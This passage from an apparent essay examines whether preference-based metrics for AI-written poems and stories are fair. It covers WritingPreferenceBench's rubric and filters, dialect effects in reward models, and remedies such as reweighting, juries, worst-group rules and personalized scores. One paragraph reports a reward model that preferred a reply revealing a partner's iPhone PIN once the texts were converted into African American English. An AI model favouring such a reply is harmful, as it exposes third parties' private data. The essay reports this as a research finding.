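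The conclusion doesn't follow if it means a hierarchy in Bourdieu's sense, because the argument also needs the premise that the panel's norms belong to a group with higher standing. A company could train its raters to admire greeting-card verse, drop every poem they disagreed about and apply the result worldwide. All three premises would be true, but nobody's taste would have been favored for its social prestige.

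### A school ladder

WritingPreferenceBench, the dataset behind *Beyond Correctness*, is a good test of the first two premises because its makers wanted to separate taste from correctness. It has 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese ones. A professional annotation service supplied the raters, four for English and seven for Chinese. To qualify, they had to critique sample texts and justify their opinions according to the rubric. Their training included 50 "consensus examples", and they discussed any disagreements as a group.

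The rubric explained its four scores by comparison with familiar kinds of writing:

| Score | Meaning | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Creative | Published work, for instance in a literary magazine |
| 2 | Competent but predictable | A standard university essay |
| 1 | Formulaic | A middle-school essay |
| 0 | Incoherent or irrelevant | Elementary-school or illiterate writing |

This is close to a list of educational levels with literary publication at the top. It is a clear example of what Bourdieu called culture's titles of nobility, which the educational system awards. For fiction, the raters also considered whether the author "shows" the story instead of "telling" it. Writing workshops commonly teach this, but fables, one of the benchmark's categories, traditionally mostly tell.

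The benchmark's choice of genres, on the other hand, reflects an omnivore's taste. Its 51 categories include martial-arts fiction, gaming fiction and the in-jokes of hip-hop and e-sports fans, all of which a snob would have left out. The benchmark assesses technique in these genres, and raters judged the jokes by criteria specific to the form, such as puns, slang and layers of irony.

So the first premise is true of WritingPreferenceBench, and its norms lean towards educated literary taste. The missing premise has only partial support. None of the listed selection criteria concerns social background, and people who rate texts for an annotation service are not obviously an elite. Their ratings could still encode a hierarchy, because people can apply a standard they learned at school without belonging to the group it favours.

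The benchmark doesn't rank English writing against Chinese, because no pair contains both. The Chinese requests were adapted to Mandarin conventions, and the English ones were kept free of references to any single English-speaking culture. This avoids favouring Americans over Nigerians, but it also excludes requests for writing rooted in one place. Within English, four people's judgement stands in for every reader's. A bilingual team checked that both panels applied the scoring standards in the same way, which assumes that the same standards suit both literatures.

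### What the filter does to a divisive poem

The rule that two of a pair's three raters had to agree is weaker than it sounds, because it can exclude a pair only when at least one rater scores both texts the same. If each rater prefers one of the two texts, at least two must prefer the same one.

The benchmark also required a gap of at least one point between the two texts' scores, and this rule has more effect. Imagine a poem that half of all raters would score 3 and the other half 0, paired with a predictable poem that everyone scores 2. Three raters are chosen at random, and the gap is the difference between the two average scores:

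| Raters who love the divisive poem | Chance | Its average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 3 | Kept, divisive poem better |
| 2 | 3/8 | 2 | Dropped |
| 1 | 3/8 | 1 | Kept, predictable poem better |
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 | Kept, predictable poem better |

By simple majority, each poem would win half the time. With the gap rule, the predictable poem is labelled better in four out of five of the pairs it keeps. Against a poem that everyone scores 1, the same rule favours the divisive poem by four to one. A filter like this therefore harms divisive writing most when the alternative is competent, which is likely to happen more often as models improve.

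The English texts that won their pairs had an average score of 2.91 out of 3. If that figure averages over raters, few of the winners can have received a low score from any rater. The winners were also much longer than the losers, averaging 1,450 words against 840, although the filter was supposed to exclude large differences in length. The apparent taste in this benchmark may partly be a preference for longer texts.

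Benchmarks have a good reason to filter, because they have to mark models right or wrong and can't do that fairly with a pair that divides readers evenly. The second premise is true of benchmarks filtered this way, but not of every combined score, since a plain average keeps the ratings of people who disagree.

### From one panel to everyone

*Beyond Correctness* also tested whether existing reward models shared the panels' preferences. Four of them were scalar models, which output a single number without any reasoning. Averaged over both languages, they agreed with the panels on 52.7% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. (Two of the four, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Leaving one of those rows out raises the average to 53.5%.)

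The paper contrasts this with 81.8% for models that reason before scoring, but that figure is the best single model's result in English. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the three reasoning models averaged 64.6% across both languages. On that average, the reasoning models still did better, but by about 12 points instead of 29.

The scalar models' results suggest that automatic metrics do not all already share one refined taste. These models may have a different taste or no consistent taste. But a developer who chooses the 81.8% model for its result and uses it to train a writing system will build the preferences of four English raters into that system.

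The third premise describes how people use scores, and it is often true. The full title of *Beyond Correctness* refers to preferences "across cultures", and other researchers have already used its pairs as an answer key. Averaging doesn't require this use, since scores on a leaderboard could be labeled "preferred by four trained raters" and be just as accurate.

### Critics, crowds and films

Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, examined whether models' choices among films follow critical acclaim or box-office success. The study shows that a prestige ranking can appear in a model's output, but it can't show what happens when people's ratings of texts are averaged.

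The study used 200 films: 80 from a critics' list that were not among the biggest box-office successes, 80 of those successes that were not on the critics' list, and 40 that were on both. Eight models, two from each of four companies, each made 20,000 choices between two films. The prompt gave only the films' titles and years and asked which one the model preferred. Films that were only on the critics' list beat films that were only box-office successes in 65.6% of matchups with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 87.8% with GPT-5.4, with the other six models in between. In each company's pair, the larger model favoured the critics' films more.

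The typical commercial film had about twelve times as many votes on IMDb as the typical acclaimed one, so the models can't simply have been repeating what people write about most. Jee and Shaw also cite survey evidence that art-house audiences are mainly professionals and university graduates. For films, then, there is some evidence for the missing premise about social standing.

The strongest predictor of how a film did with the models was its average rating from IMDb users. These users also rated the acclaimed films higher, with a median of 7.81 against 6.98 for the commercial ones. Jee and Shaw attribute much of the commercial films' disadvantage to these low user ratings. This explanation holds for the gap between commercial films and films that had both kinds of success, which falls from 1.19 standard deviations to 0.15 after adjusting for period, number of votes and user rating. But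 the same adjustment only reduces acclaimed films' lead over commercial ones from 0.97 to 0.70. The models' choices therefore did not just reflect popular opinion, although the adjustment is uncertain because so few acclaimed films have as many votes as a blockbuster.

People choose which films to watch, so a film's IMDb average doesn't represent the opinion of the general public. Someone who seeks out *Pather Panchali*, a Bengali film from 1955, is probably inclined to like it.

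The ranking also depended on the prompt. Three ways of asking which film a model preferred gave similar rankings, with correlations of about 0.85. Asking for a recommendation to a general audience gave a very different ranking, which correlated with the others at 0.26 to 0.31. A model that favours acclaimed films therefore won't necessarily recommend them to someone who wants something undemanding. The risk of an unsuitable recommendation is greater when a person just asks for "a good film", because the model has to guess which ranking they want.

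Only 12 of the 80 acclaimed films were in English, compared with 69 of the 80 commercial ones, so the preference for acclaimed films was not a preference for Hollywood. If this preference reflects a hierarchy, it ranks audiences more by class than by nation, though the critics' list leans towards Western Europe and North America. Jee and Shaw leave open whether the pattern comes from the text that models learn from or from the people who rate their answers.

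### Eight novels without their names

An anonymous poem has no reputation for a model to draw on, as a well-known film does, so blind rating might seem to remove any hierarchy. In a small experiment reported in *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test*, van Cranenburgh and Koolen (2020) gave 48 people from their own social network 250-word fragments of eight Dutch novels, without authors or titles, and asked them to rate how literary each one was from 1 to 7. They compared these ratings with an earlier survey of about 14,000 readers, who had rated novels they knew by author and title.

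Most of the 48 readers ranked the fragments in an order that correlated with the survey's ranking at more than 0.4, and the correlation for the average scores was a little under 0.5. So readers partly reproduced the survey's ranking without seeing the names. Two thrillers that had come 147th and 156th out of 401 novels in the survey came fourth and third out of eight, ahead of a literary novel that had come 7th. Low prestige may have hurt the thrillers' ranking in the survey, but they may also be better written than plotted, which would help them here because a fragment shows style and hardly any plot.

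Readers in the survey had rated literary novels by women half a point lower than those by men. Van Cranenburgh and Koolen report that the gap between male and female authors shrank in the blind test, where the four fragments by women and the four by men both averaged about 4.5. But among the five literary novels, the two by men still averaged 5.05 and the three by women 4.4. With so few books, either result could easily be due to chance.

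Signs of rank also remain in a text after the names are removed. Several readers called one fragment unliterary and gave its mention of a footballer as a reason. They could recognise a low-status subject without knowing who had written about it.

However, readers were judging how literary the fragment was. A reader can know that football doesn't count as literary and still enjoy reading about it. The answers show that readers know the hierarchy, but not that they agree with it. The same is true of raters who decide whether a story belongs in a literary magazine. Asking these raters whether they enjoyed the story might produce a different winner, as the general-audience prompt did for films.

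### Dialect and home values

Dialect also signals a writer's social group, even when ratings are blind. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. After a program converted the texts into African American English, which has its own grammar and pronunciation, the models picked the better reply 4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. All 17 scored the mainstream version of a reply above the converted one, even when the prompt was also in African American English.

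Much of this apparent hierarchy may come from the conversion. In an earlier study, students who spoke the dialect rated one part of the method only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 pairs written by people. Six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American English version higher, and two showed no clear difference. This test isn't ideal either, because the texts were mostly tweets and the models scored them without a prompt.

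A newer study, *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), found no uniform penalty. It gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in both dialects, with identical answers. Eight had a significant preference, but its direction changed with the task. On average, the models favoured the mainstream version of algorithm problems and the African American English version of logic and planning problems, and all the effects were small. In one family of models, further training reversed the preference. Dialect does influence these scores, but a hierarchy would require a more consistent preference for one dialect.

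Neither study used poems or stories, where a writer may choose a dialect for its sound or for a character's voice. It is also unclear whether speakers of African American English want a chatbot to use the dialect. Mire and colleagues cite research in which speakers found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that didn't. A reward model that steers replies towards mainstream English may therefore match what some speakers prefer, though that preference could itself reflect the dialect's low status.

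A preference for some groups' writing can also enter before anyone rates anything. To select web pages for training GPT-3, OpenAI used a quality filter that favoured pages resembling books, Wikipedia articles and pages popular on Reddit. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and applied it to articles from US high-school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas.

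Each of these effects was small. Doubling local home values added one percentage point to a school's average score, and all the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools. By the study's formula, a school in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees would score about 8 points higher than one in a half-rural county where 20% have them and homes cost a quarter as much. By comparison, scores for opinion pieces about the presidential election and those about food differed by 35 points.

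The filter's scores didn't follow literary prestige, though. It scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below Pulitzer-winning novels and non-fiction, and even below fan fiction. It also didn't score reliable news sources above unreliable ones. It gave higher scores to text that resembled its reference collection, which happened to favour wealthier places but not the most prestigious kinds of writing.

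### The reign of popular taste

The opposite complaint is that averaging ordinary people's ratings lets popular taste decide everything. Highbrows made up 354 of Peterson and Kern's 11,321 respondents, or about 3%. In a random sample with equally weighted ratings, their preferences would hardly affect the average. The general readers who preferred prompted AI writing would outweigh the creative-writing graduates in the same way.

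Most of the original argument fails for a score of this kind. Arena gives its voters no rubric or training and doesn't require them to agree. Only the third premise still applies, when people read Arena's creative-writing leaderboard as a list of the models that write best instead of the ones voters preferred. Popular taste can crowd out other tastes without forming a hierarchy in Bourdieu's sense, because it prevails when more people share it, whatever their social standing.

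Majority preference and prestige can coincide. In the United States, mainstream English is both the majority's variety and the more prestigious one. If most raters marked down stories in African American English, an ordinary average would reproduce the social ranking of the two varieties, even without experts or a literary rubric. How reward models score reasoning problems does not show whether raters do this with stories.

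The original argument is strongest for benchmarks like WritingPreferenceBench, where trained raters apply a literary standard, a filter removes close calls and others reuse the result. Even there, the evidence for a hierarchy comes from the rubric, not from proof that the raters' choices follow social class. A defender could say, with Hume, that trained readers notice more. Bourdieu would answer that noticing depends on a code that families and schools pass on unequally. Both could be right. In Hume's example, the leather and iron really were in the wine, but a person who grew up with wine is more likely to taste them. A panel's verdict could then be accurate about the texts and still favour people with a particular upbringing.

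Readers whose tastes are neither prestigious nor common can lose under both systems. An expert panel may never include them, and other readers will usually outvote them in a lay average. A mean could still favour a text they love, as it favoured story R, but only if somebody recruits them, they feel strongly enough, and the majority doesn't mind the text.

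## What would make such a metric unfair

Readers can lose out without being treated unfairly. Imagine an app that sends one AI-written poem a day to 100 readers, of whom 80 prefer rhyme and 20 prefer free verse. If they vote on what to receive, rhyme wins every day. Whether the 20 have a complaint depends on what they are entitled to. It might be an equal vote (which they had), an accurate measure of their tastes, or a poem they enjoy. Other people may have complaints too, such as a poet whose dialect lowers her score or a rater whose answers the researchers threw away.

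### An equal say

By the simplest standard, a metric is unfair to any rater whose judgement counts for less than another's. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, if a site counts each comparison as one vote, a visitor who makes 200 comparisons has as much influence as 200 visitors who make one each.

*Whose?*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, describes how such imbalances grow. In its example, developers train an AI assistant for academic peer review on reviewers' past work. A senior professor writes 800-word reviews, while a junior researcher who works 60 hours a week writes 400-word ones. If the developers treat length as a sign of expertise and collect more data from the professor, the assistant will suit the professor better. The junior researcher will then use it less and supply even less data.

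Counting every reader's vote equally can still produce unequal results. A metric built from the poetry app's votes scores rhyme higher every time, so it always matches the choice of 80 readers and never that of the other 20.

### Equal accuracy

Those 20 readers might say that a fair metric should predict everyone's preferences equally well. If the app has to use one score for everybody, the only way to do this is to favour rhyme half the time, at random. The metric's accuracy is then 50% for every reader, down from an average of 80%. Real tastes are rarely so neatly opposed, but equal accuracy can conflict with equal votes and leave most people worse off.

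*From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues, 2025) measured how unequal the accuracy of preference models is, using people's ratings of AI-generated images, street photos of Montreal and 100 jokes. None of this was AI-generated writing, so the results apply to poems only by analogy, and the jokes are the closest match.

Their measures come from economics, where they describe income inequality. Suppose a metric picks the wrong poem for four readers 10%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. The largest gap between two readers is 30 points. The Kuznets ratio divides the total error of the top fifth of people by that of the bottom fifth; with only four readers, dividing the highest error rate by the lowest gives 4. The Gini coefficient is the average difference across all pairs of readers, including each reader paired with themselves, divided by twice the mean, here 0.31. It would be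 0 if the metric were equally accurate for everyone. Doubling every reader's error would double the largest gap but leave the other two measures unchanged, because they are relative.

For the images, Gowaikar and colleagues compared a general-purpose model with a version trained on users' choices between pairs of images. Among users who appeared in the training data and had more than 20 test comparisons, training raised average accuracy from 51% to 65%. Accuracy also became more equal across users by two measures, with the Gini coefficient falling from 0.11 to 0.08 and the Kuznets ratio from 3.5 to 2.4. The gap between the best-served and worst-served users stayed at 92 points. Some of the variation between users is chance. With 20 comparisons per user, a metric that was 65% accurate for everybody would still show a standard deviation of about 11 points, compared with the 18 observed.

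The photo data came from 22 people, chosen for their diversity, who made 19,990 comparisons on 35 criteria such as how welcoming a place looked. The models were right only 50% to 52% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. Their accuracy was fairly equal, with a largest gap of 7 or 8 points, but only because they did about equally badly for everyone. None of the five corrections that Gowaikar and colleagues tried made a clear difference.

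For the jokes, they chose 1,000 people with especially varied tastes and trained a model to predict their ratings. They compared three ways of rescaling the ratings before training. Min-max scaling stretches each person's ratings to fill the range from −1 to 1. Normalisation adjusts for each person's average and spread. Mehestan scaling uses everyone's rating patterns and is meant to preserve preferences that people share even if they use the scale differently.

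| Scaling | Mean error | Largest gap | Gini | Kuznets ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 4.84 |
| Normalisation | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 4.81 |
| Mehestan | 0.89 | 2.19 | 0.10 | 2.81 |

Mehestan scaling is the fairest method by the two relative measures, but it more than tripled the mean error and nearly tripled the largest gap. It may also have been the worst method for the person with the largest error. Under min-max scaling, that person's error was at most about 1.04, because the lowest error can't be above the mean of 0.26 and the largest gap was 0.78. Under Mehestan scaling, it was at least 2.19.

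Gowaikar and colleagues appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off do, and on these figures the correction would fail his test. But part of the increase in error may come from a change of units, since each method rescales the ratings the model has to predict. If so, we can't tell from the raw errors how much the correction reduced accuracy.

The joke model gave each joke one score for everybody, so it was bound to be least accurate for people with an unusual sense of humour. A metric that gives each poem one score has the same limitation. Measuring the size of this effect for poems requires data that record who gave each rating, and Gowaikar and colleagues name five well-known preference datasets that lack this information.

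### Readers left with poor text

An app can use a metric that predicts everybody's preferences perfectly and still send some readers nothing they like. The metric might correctly predict that the 20 free-verse readers will give every poem they receive a 2 out of 10. Since the metric is accurate, their complaint is about the poems. If the app owes every group something worth reading, it has to send free verse on some days, even though 80% of readers would prefer something else.

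Readers can also get poor text because of how they write their requests, even if they want the same answer as everybody else. In one test by Mire and colleagues, a user asks for their partner's iPhone PIN, and a reward model correctly scored a refusal above a reply that gave the PIN. After a program converted the question and both replies into African American English, the same model preferred the reply that gave the PIN. Yang found that language models' accuracy on reasoning problems was about 3 percentage points lower when the problems were in this dialect. Translating the problems into other languages or adding typing errors lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

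### Writers marked down for their style

If schools, magazines or websites use a metric to score human writing as well as AI output, a writer may lose marks for a style common in her community. This can happen even if the metric is equally accurate for every reader.

Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, asked 498 speakers of African American English difficult questions about two short videos, such as what colour a woman's watch was. A simulated chatbot suggested answers, in mainstream English for one video and in African American English for the other. Overall, participants relied on the mainstream version more, trusted it more and preferred it. A metric that predicted these preferences perfectly would usually score African American English lower. If a magazine used the metric to screen poems, a poet who writes in African American English would lose marks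 because of how people want a chatbot to talk.

These participants may have disliked the imitation rather than the dialect. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) reports that people often found some models' text more heavily African American than transcripts of real speech, and that Black Americans wanted at least the option of using the dialect with AI tools. In *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025), speakers of the dialect rated chatbots that used different amounts of it. Text chatbots often got lower ratings when they used the dialect, but a spoken chatbot got higher ratings with an African American voice and some dialect features. None of these studies tested how the same people would judge a poem by a Black poet.

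A strict rule would require the metric to give a dialect poem and its mainstream translation the same score. That would protect the poet from prejudice, but it would make the metric less accurate for readers who prefer one version, and the dialect may be part of what makes the poem good. Checking the scores of individual words wouldn't show whether the metric is unfair. When Yang gave ten reward models single words as answers to a question, they scored words found only in dialect texts above words found only in mainstream ones, but their preferences between whole texts were mixed.

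### A fair hearing

*Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) describes the wrong done to a speaker as a knower when a hearer gives them less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* explains that the most important cases involve prejudice about the speaker's social identity. For example, a project manager might discard a Nigerian rater's scores because he assumes that Nigerians can't judge English poetry.

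Gowaikar and colleagues treat unequal accuracy as a sign of epistemic injustice, the broader category that includes testimonial injustice. This stretches the idea too far. When a model wrongly predicts that a woman will laugh at a joke, nobody has disbelieved anything she said, and the error may come from her unusual sense of humour rather than prejudice. A consensus filter that drops her ratings is closer to what Fricker describes, because it treats her answers as unreliable, but it would do the same to anyone with unusual taste. The case would fit Fricker's definition better if the researchers noticed that the filter mostly removed one group's ratings and kept using it because they assumed those ratings were worthless.

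Giving raters a fair hearing can also conflict with weighting their ratings equally. Suppose five raters read a poem built around a Yoruba proverb. Four enjoy it, but the fifth, who grew up with the proverb, gives the poem a 1 because the model has reversed the proverb's meaning. Averaging reduces her knowledge to one low score among five. Taking that knowledge seriously means giving her more weight than the others on this point, or correcting the poem before anyone rates it. If she just dislikes proverbs, the others can hear her out and still outvote her fairly.

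### The same text for everyone

It is unclear whether fair treatment means giving everyone the same text. Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, call the two possibilities invariance, where a system behaves identically for different social groups, and adaptation, where its behaviour varies between them. They studied suggested replies to messages, like those in email programs. Across five case studies, 491 crowd workers in the United States saw messages that varied in names, parental terms such as "Mom", countries, features of African American English, or informal spelling. The workers said which of two replies they would use, and whether suggestions should generally adapt to that feature.

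Participants were more willing to have replies adapt to informal style than to names. An informal reply was unusable in 9.5% of cases when the message was casual and in 28.6% when it was less casual. Participants disagreed about whether replies should adapt to dialect, with similar shares answering "always" and "never". Self-identified speakers of African American English were more likely than the others to answer "sometimes" or "always", but there were only 14 of them. When participants wrote their own replies to messages in the dialect, almost none used it.

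Supporters of adaptation said it made replies more natural and respected cultural differences. Some opponents wanted "correct" English, which, as Lucy and colleagues point out, often means the English promoted by white Americans. Others worried about stereotypes, or thought a machine speaking in dialect might offend people.

Some fairness tests assume one of these views. A researcher who changes only the name in a request for a birthday poem, from Annie to Salim, and expects the same poem is assuming invariance. That seems right when the name gives no information about what the user wants. It would be a poor test if one user asked for a poem for a wedding in Lagos and another for a wedding in Leeds, since a poem that suited either city might disappoint both. A better standard there is that the two poems be equally good, but judging this requires readers who know both kinds of wedding.

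As a compromise, some participants suggested letting users control the adaptation, for example by choosing pronouns from a menu. A poetry app could likewise ask users which style they want instead of guessing from their names or dialects. That would avoid many false assumptions, but it wouldn't help people who don't know what to choose.

### When losing a vote is unfair

Someone could object that losing a vote on taste is never an injustice. If a book club picks a thriller when one member wanted poetry, nobody has wronged her. She had a vote, she may win next month, and she can read poetry at home. The objection also seems right about a leaderboard that people look at out of curiosity.

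The case for averaging is much weaker when the same people lose every time and can't go elsewhere. A book club votes again each month, but a reward model applies the same learned preferences to every text it scores. If developers use it to train a popular chatbot, those preferences may set the chatbot's default style. Suppose the default is rhyming poetry. A user who dislikes rhyme can avoid it if the chatbot reliably writes good free verse when asked. But if training has made the chatbot bad at anything but rhyme, and every competing chatbot learned from similar ratings, the user has no good alternative. Some philosophers of art would add that people have an interest in many aesthetic cultures existing side by side, each shaped mainly by its own members, and that a single default could damage this even if individual users didn't mind.

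The objection also fails when the score decides something more important than what to read. A student whose school marks essays with a metric can't choose another marker, and a lower mark may affect her education. If a platform pays writers by score, those who write in a dialect readers dislike earn less. Raters can also lose money if a crowdsourcing site drops workers who disagree with the majority, which punishes them for unusual taste. A magazine that rejects every submission below a certain score turns writers away before an editor has read their work.

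A low mark in these settings can be fair. A spelling test, for example, can take marks off for misspellings even if one group makes more of them. A complaint of unfairness is strongest when the score depends on a taste unrelated to its purpose, as when a history essay loses marks for sounding translated. Fairness is harder to judge in poetry, because it is often unclear which tastes are relevant. A school or magazine can at least publish its standard in advance and let people appeal to a human reader.

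### Reweighting and juries

The easiest way to correct for an unrepresentative panel is to reweight the raters. An evaluator decides which groups matter, then multiplies the weight of each group's ratings by its share of the intended audience divided by its share of the panel. If 10 of 100 raters are over 60 but 30% of the app's users are, each older rater counts three times and each younger one about 0.78 times.

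Weighting makes the average less precise, about as precise as one from 69 equally weighted raters, and it leaves ten people to represent everyone over 60. *Whose?* recommends stratified sampling, which recruits enough people from each group at the start. This avoids the large weights but costs more per useful answer. Neither method changes the outcome for a group that is a genuine minority. The free-verse readers are 20% of the audience, so correct weights still give their ratings 20% of the total weight.

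Modelling a jury makes the choice of weights explicit. Developers train a model to predict how each rater would score a text. They then choose a jury, perhaps three poets and nine general readers, and average the scores the model predicts for them. They can change the jury without collecting new ratings.

That flexibility gives a lot of power to whoever picks the jury. When Chakrabarty and colleagues compared prompted AI excerpts with human ones, the winner changed from the AI to the human once trained writers had about 24% of the weight. A jury of twelve with the same preferences would pick the AI if it included two writers, but the human if it included three. The jurors also never read the poem, since a model predicts their ratings. If the model predicts some groups less accurately than others, a seat for one of those groups may represent a stereotype of its taste.

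### Protecting the worst-off group

Another approach is to judge each text by its score with the group that likes it least, and choose the text for which this score is highest. Suppose 90% of readers belong to one group and 10% to another, and their average scores for three poems are as follows:

| | Majority (90%) | Minority (10%) | Mean of all readers | Lower group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
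| Satire | 9 | 2 | 8.3 | 2 |
| Elegy | 7 | 5 | 6.8 | 5 |
| Haiku | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The satire has the highest mean rating, but the haiku wins under the worst-group rule. The haiku's lower group score is only 0.2 points above the elegy's, although the majority rates the haiku 1.8 points below the elegy. The rule also relies on comparing one group's scores with another's, which is as doubtful here as it is for a mean.

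A less drastic version sets a minimum rating for every group, then picks the text with the highest mean among those that meet it. With a minimum of 4, the elegy wins. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) shows how to train a model under similar limits on the harm to any person or group, and protecting the worst-off is a special case of its method. The method assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of a text, which is a strong assumption for poetry, and it still requires someone to choose the minimum.

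The result also depends on how the evaluator divides readers into groups. If half of the minority gave the haiku a 9 and the other half gave it a 2, the minority's average would still be 5.5. But if the evaluator treated the two halves as separate groups, the haiku's lowest group average would be 2 and the elegy would win. Dividing readers more finely reveals disagreement that an average would hide, but it leaves fewer raters in each group, so each group's score is less certain. The metric also doesn't protect readers who belong to none of the named groups.

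If the app can send different poems to different people, it doesn't have to favour one group over another. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of reader who prefer different texts. Each type gets a utility of 1 from its favourite and 0 from the other text. Sending everyone the same text gives an average utility of 0.5, while sending each type its favourite gives 1. Their method also handles overlapping groups, such as older readers and readers of free verse, without learning separately for every combination. Ten groups could produce 1,024 combinations.

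The method requires each user's group memberships, both in training and afterwards, so the app would have to collect or infer personal information. Small groups also require a lot of data. If a group makes up 1% of users, 10,000 comparisons from random users include only about 100 from that group. Brodkey and colleagues suggest adding a group that contains everyone, to cover readers who fit nowhere else. But the guarantee for that group applies to its average, so one unusual reader could still do badly. And if group membership doesn't predict taste, the worst-case guarantee is no better than before.

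### Proportional representation

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that if slightly more than half of raters prefer one of two texts, both the usual training method and Nash learning can produce a model that always writes that text. If a few raters changed their minds, the model would always write the other. The paper proposes that each text should appear roughly as often as people rank it first.

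In the poetry app, this means sending rhyme on about four days out of five and free verse on the rest, so both groups sometimes get the style they prefer. But if everyone receives the same poem, it suits its reader 80% × 80% + 20% × 20% = 68% of the time, compared with 80% if the app always sent rhyme.

One way to get exact proportions is to pick a rater at random each time and use that person's favourite, a rule called random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their setting, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule. But using it requires knowing people's favourites, which comparisons alone may not reveal. Suppose half the raters rank a sonnet first, a haiku second and a limerick third, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every comparison ends in a tie, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. Yet the haiku is nobody's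 favourite in the first case and the favourite of a third of the raters in the second.

Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares are possible given the comparisons, and train the model to stay close to them. Nobody has to define groups in advance, a major advantage over the worst-group rule. But the method can guarantee each group only some fraction of its proportional share, and it uses only first choices. Exact proportionality would never select a poem that everyone ranks second, even though that poem might be the best compromise. The method includes a setting that moves the result back towards the majority's choice, so the developer decides how much proportionality to give up.

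### Separate and personal scores

Evaluators can also keep the groups' scores separate. *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) proposes this for evaluating how models interpret literature. In a story by the Danish writer Karen Blixen, the narrator compares an old woman's arrival in Copenhagen to entering the new Jerusalem. One scholar may see a hint of her approaching death and another a gentle joke, yet each can recognise that the text supports the other's reading. Under the proposal, scholars would separately record factual errors, how well a reading is supported, and how plausible it is. Evaluators would keep a separate profile for each tradition of judging literature, adapt the rubric locally, and pool scores only with evidence that they are comparable.

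For poems, this might mean reporting that a ghazal scores 8 with readers of Urdu poetry and 4 with readers of English free verse. A user would learn more from those scores than from an average of 6, but a developer couldn't use them to decide which model to release. Small traditions may have few qualified readers, and Hershcovich and colleagues acknowledge that specialists' conventions can exclude people too. They also say that researchers still need to test whether scholars can reliably distinguish good support for a claim from their own agreement with it. Someone also has to decide what counts as a tradition, and a reader who grew up with two traditions, or with none of those chosen, won't find a profile that fits.

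A personal metric scores each text separately for each reader. The reader rates some poems, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the app sends them the poem with the highest predicted score. The 80 readers get rhyme and the 20 get free verse, so the majority doesn't outvote the minority and there is no need to divide readers into groups.

A personal metric needs far more data about each person than the other remedies do. In the Montreal study, each participant made at least 500 comparisons, but these were spread over 35 criteria, with an average of about 26 per person per criterion across the dataset. Giving the model a separate set of learned numbers for each participant left its accuracy at about 50%. New readers have no ratings to learn from, and there is no longer a shared score for comparing systems. If most readers' metrics predict that they won't like the dialect poet's work,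 those readers may never see it, so she gains little. A personal metric also depends on readers having settled tastes, which someone who opens the app without knowing what they want doesn't have.

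## Users who are unsure what they want

Four people each ask a chatbot for a poem to read aloud at a wedding. Ruth doesn't mind what kind of poem she gets, as long as the names are right. Karim has hardly read any poetry and doesn't yet know what he likes. Elsie likes plain, funny poems but suspects a proper wedding poem should be solemn, so she doesn't trust her taste. Tomas would recognise the right poem if he saw it, but he can't describe it.

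Ruth is indifferent, Karim hasn't formed a taste yet, Elsie doubts hers, and Tomas can't put his into words. Strictly speaking, only Karim and Elsie are unsure what they want. But all four may type the same short request, and the chatbot can't tell from it which kind of user it has.

These four users would behave differently later. Ruth wouldn't spend a minute swapping one decent poem for another. Karim's choices would depend on what he had just read, but would probably settle as he read more. Elsie would choose the funny poem in private, but waver if she thought someone was judging her. Tomas would choose quickly and consistently between finished poems, though no one could predict his choices from his request.

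Language models may choose for a user even when the user's stated preferences don't settle the choice. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave two models 60 comparisons between bundles of items that a person's listed preferences didn't settle. The models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they could handle similar comparisons in which one bundle was clearly better. Instead, they used a lexicographic rule, which lets the highest-ranked item decide. By that rule, a user who ranks humour above rhyme and rhyme above brevity would get a long funny poem instead of a short rhyming one, even though the user never said that humour mattered more than rhyme and brevity together.

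### Votes close to fifty-fifty

Raters who are unsure what they want have less influence on an average than raters who are sure. Suppose a panel compares poems P and Q many times. Half the raters are sure and choose P 95% of the time. The other half lean towards Q but still choose P 45% of the time. P wins 70% of all comparisons, the average of 95% and 45%, although half the raters prefer Q. The Bradley-Terry model would put P 147 points above Q on Arena's scale.

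In 100 comparisons, a rater who is sure they prefer P gives it 90 more votes than Q. A rater who leans towards Q gives Q only 10 more votes than P, so it takes nine such raters to balance the first.

A "tie" button can widen the gap. In this table, the first half of the panel always chooses P 95% of the time, and only the answers of the half who prefer Q change:

| Answers from the half who prefer Q | P's share of wins |
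|---|---|
| Q 95% of the time | 50% |
| Q 55% of the time | 70% |
| Always "tie", counted as half a win for each poem | 72.5% |
| Always "tie", with ties discarded | 95% |

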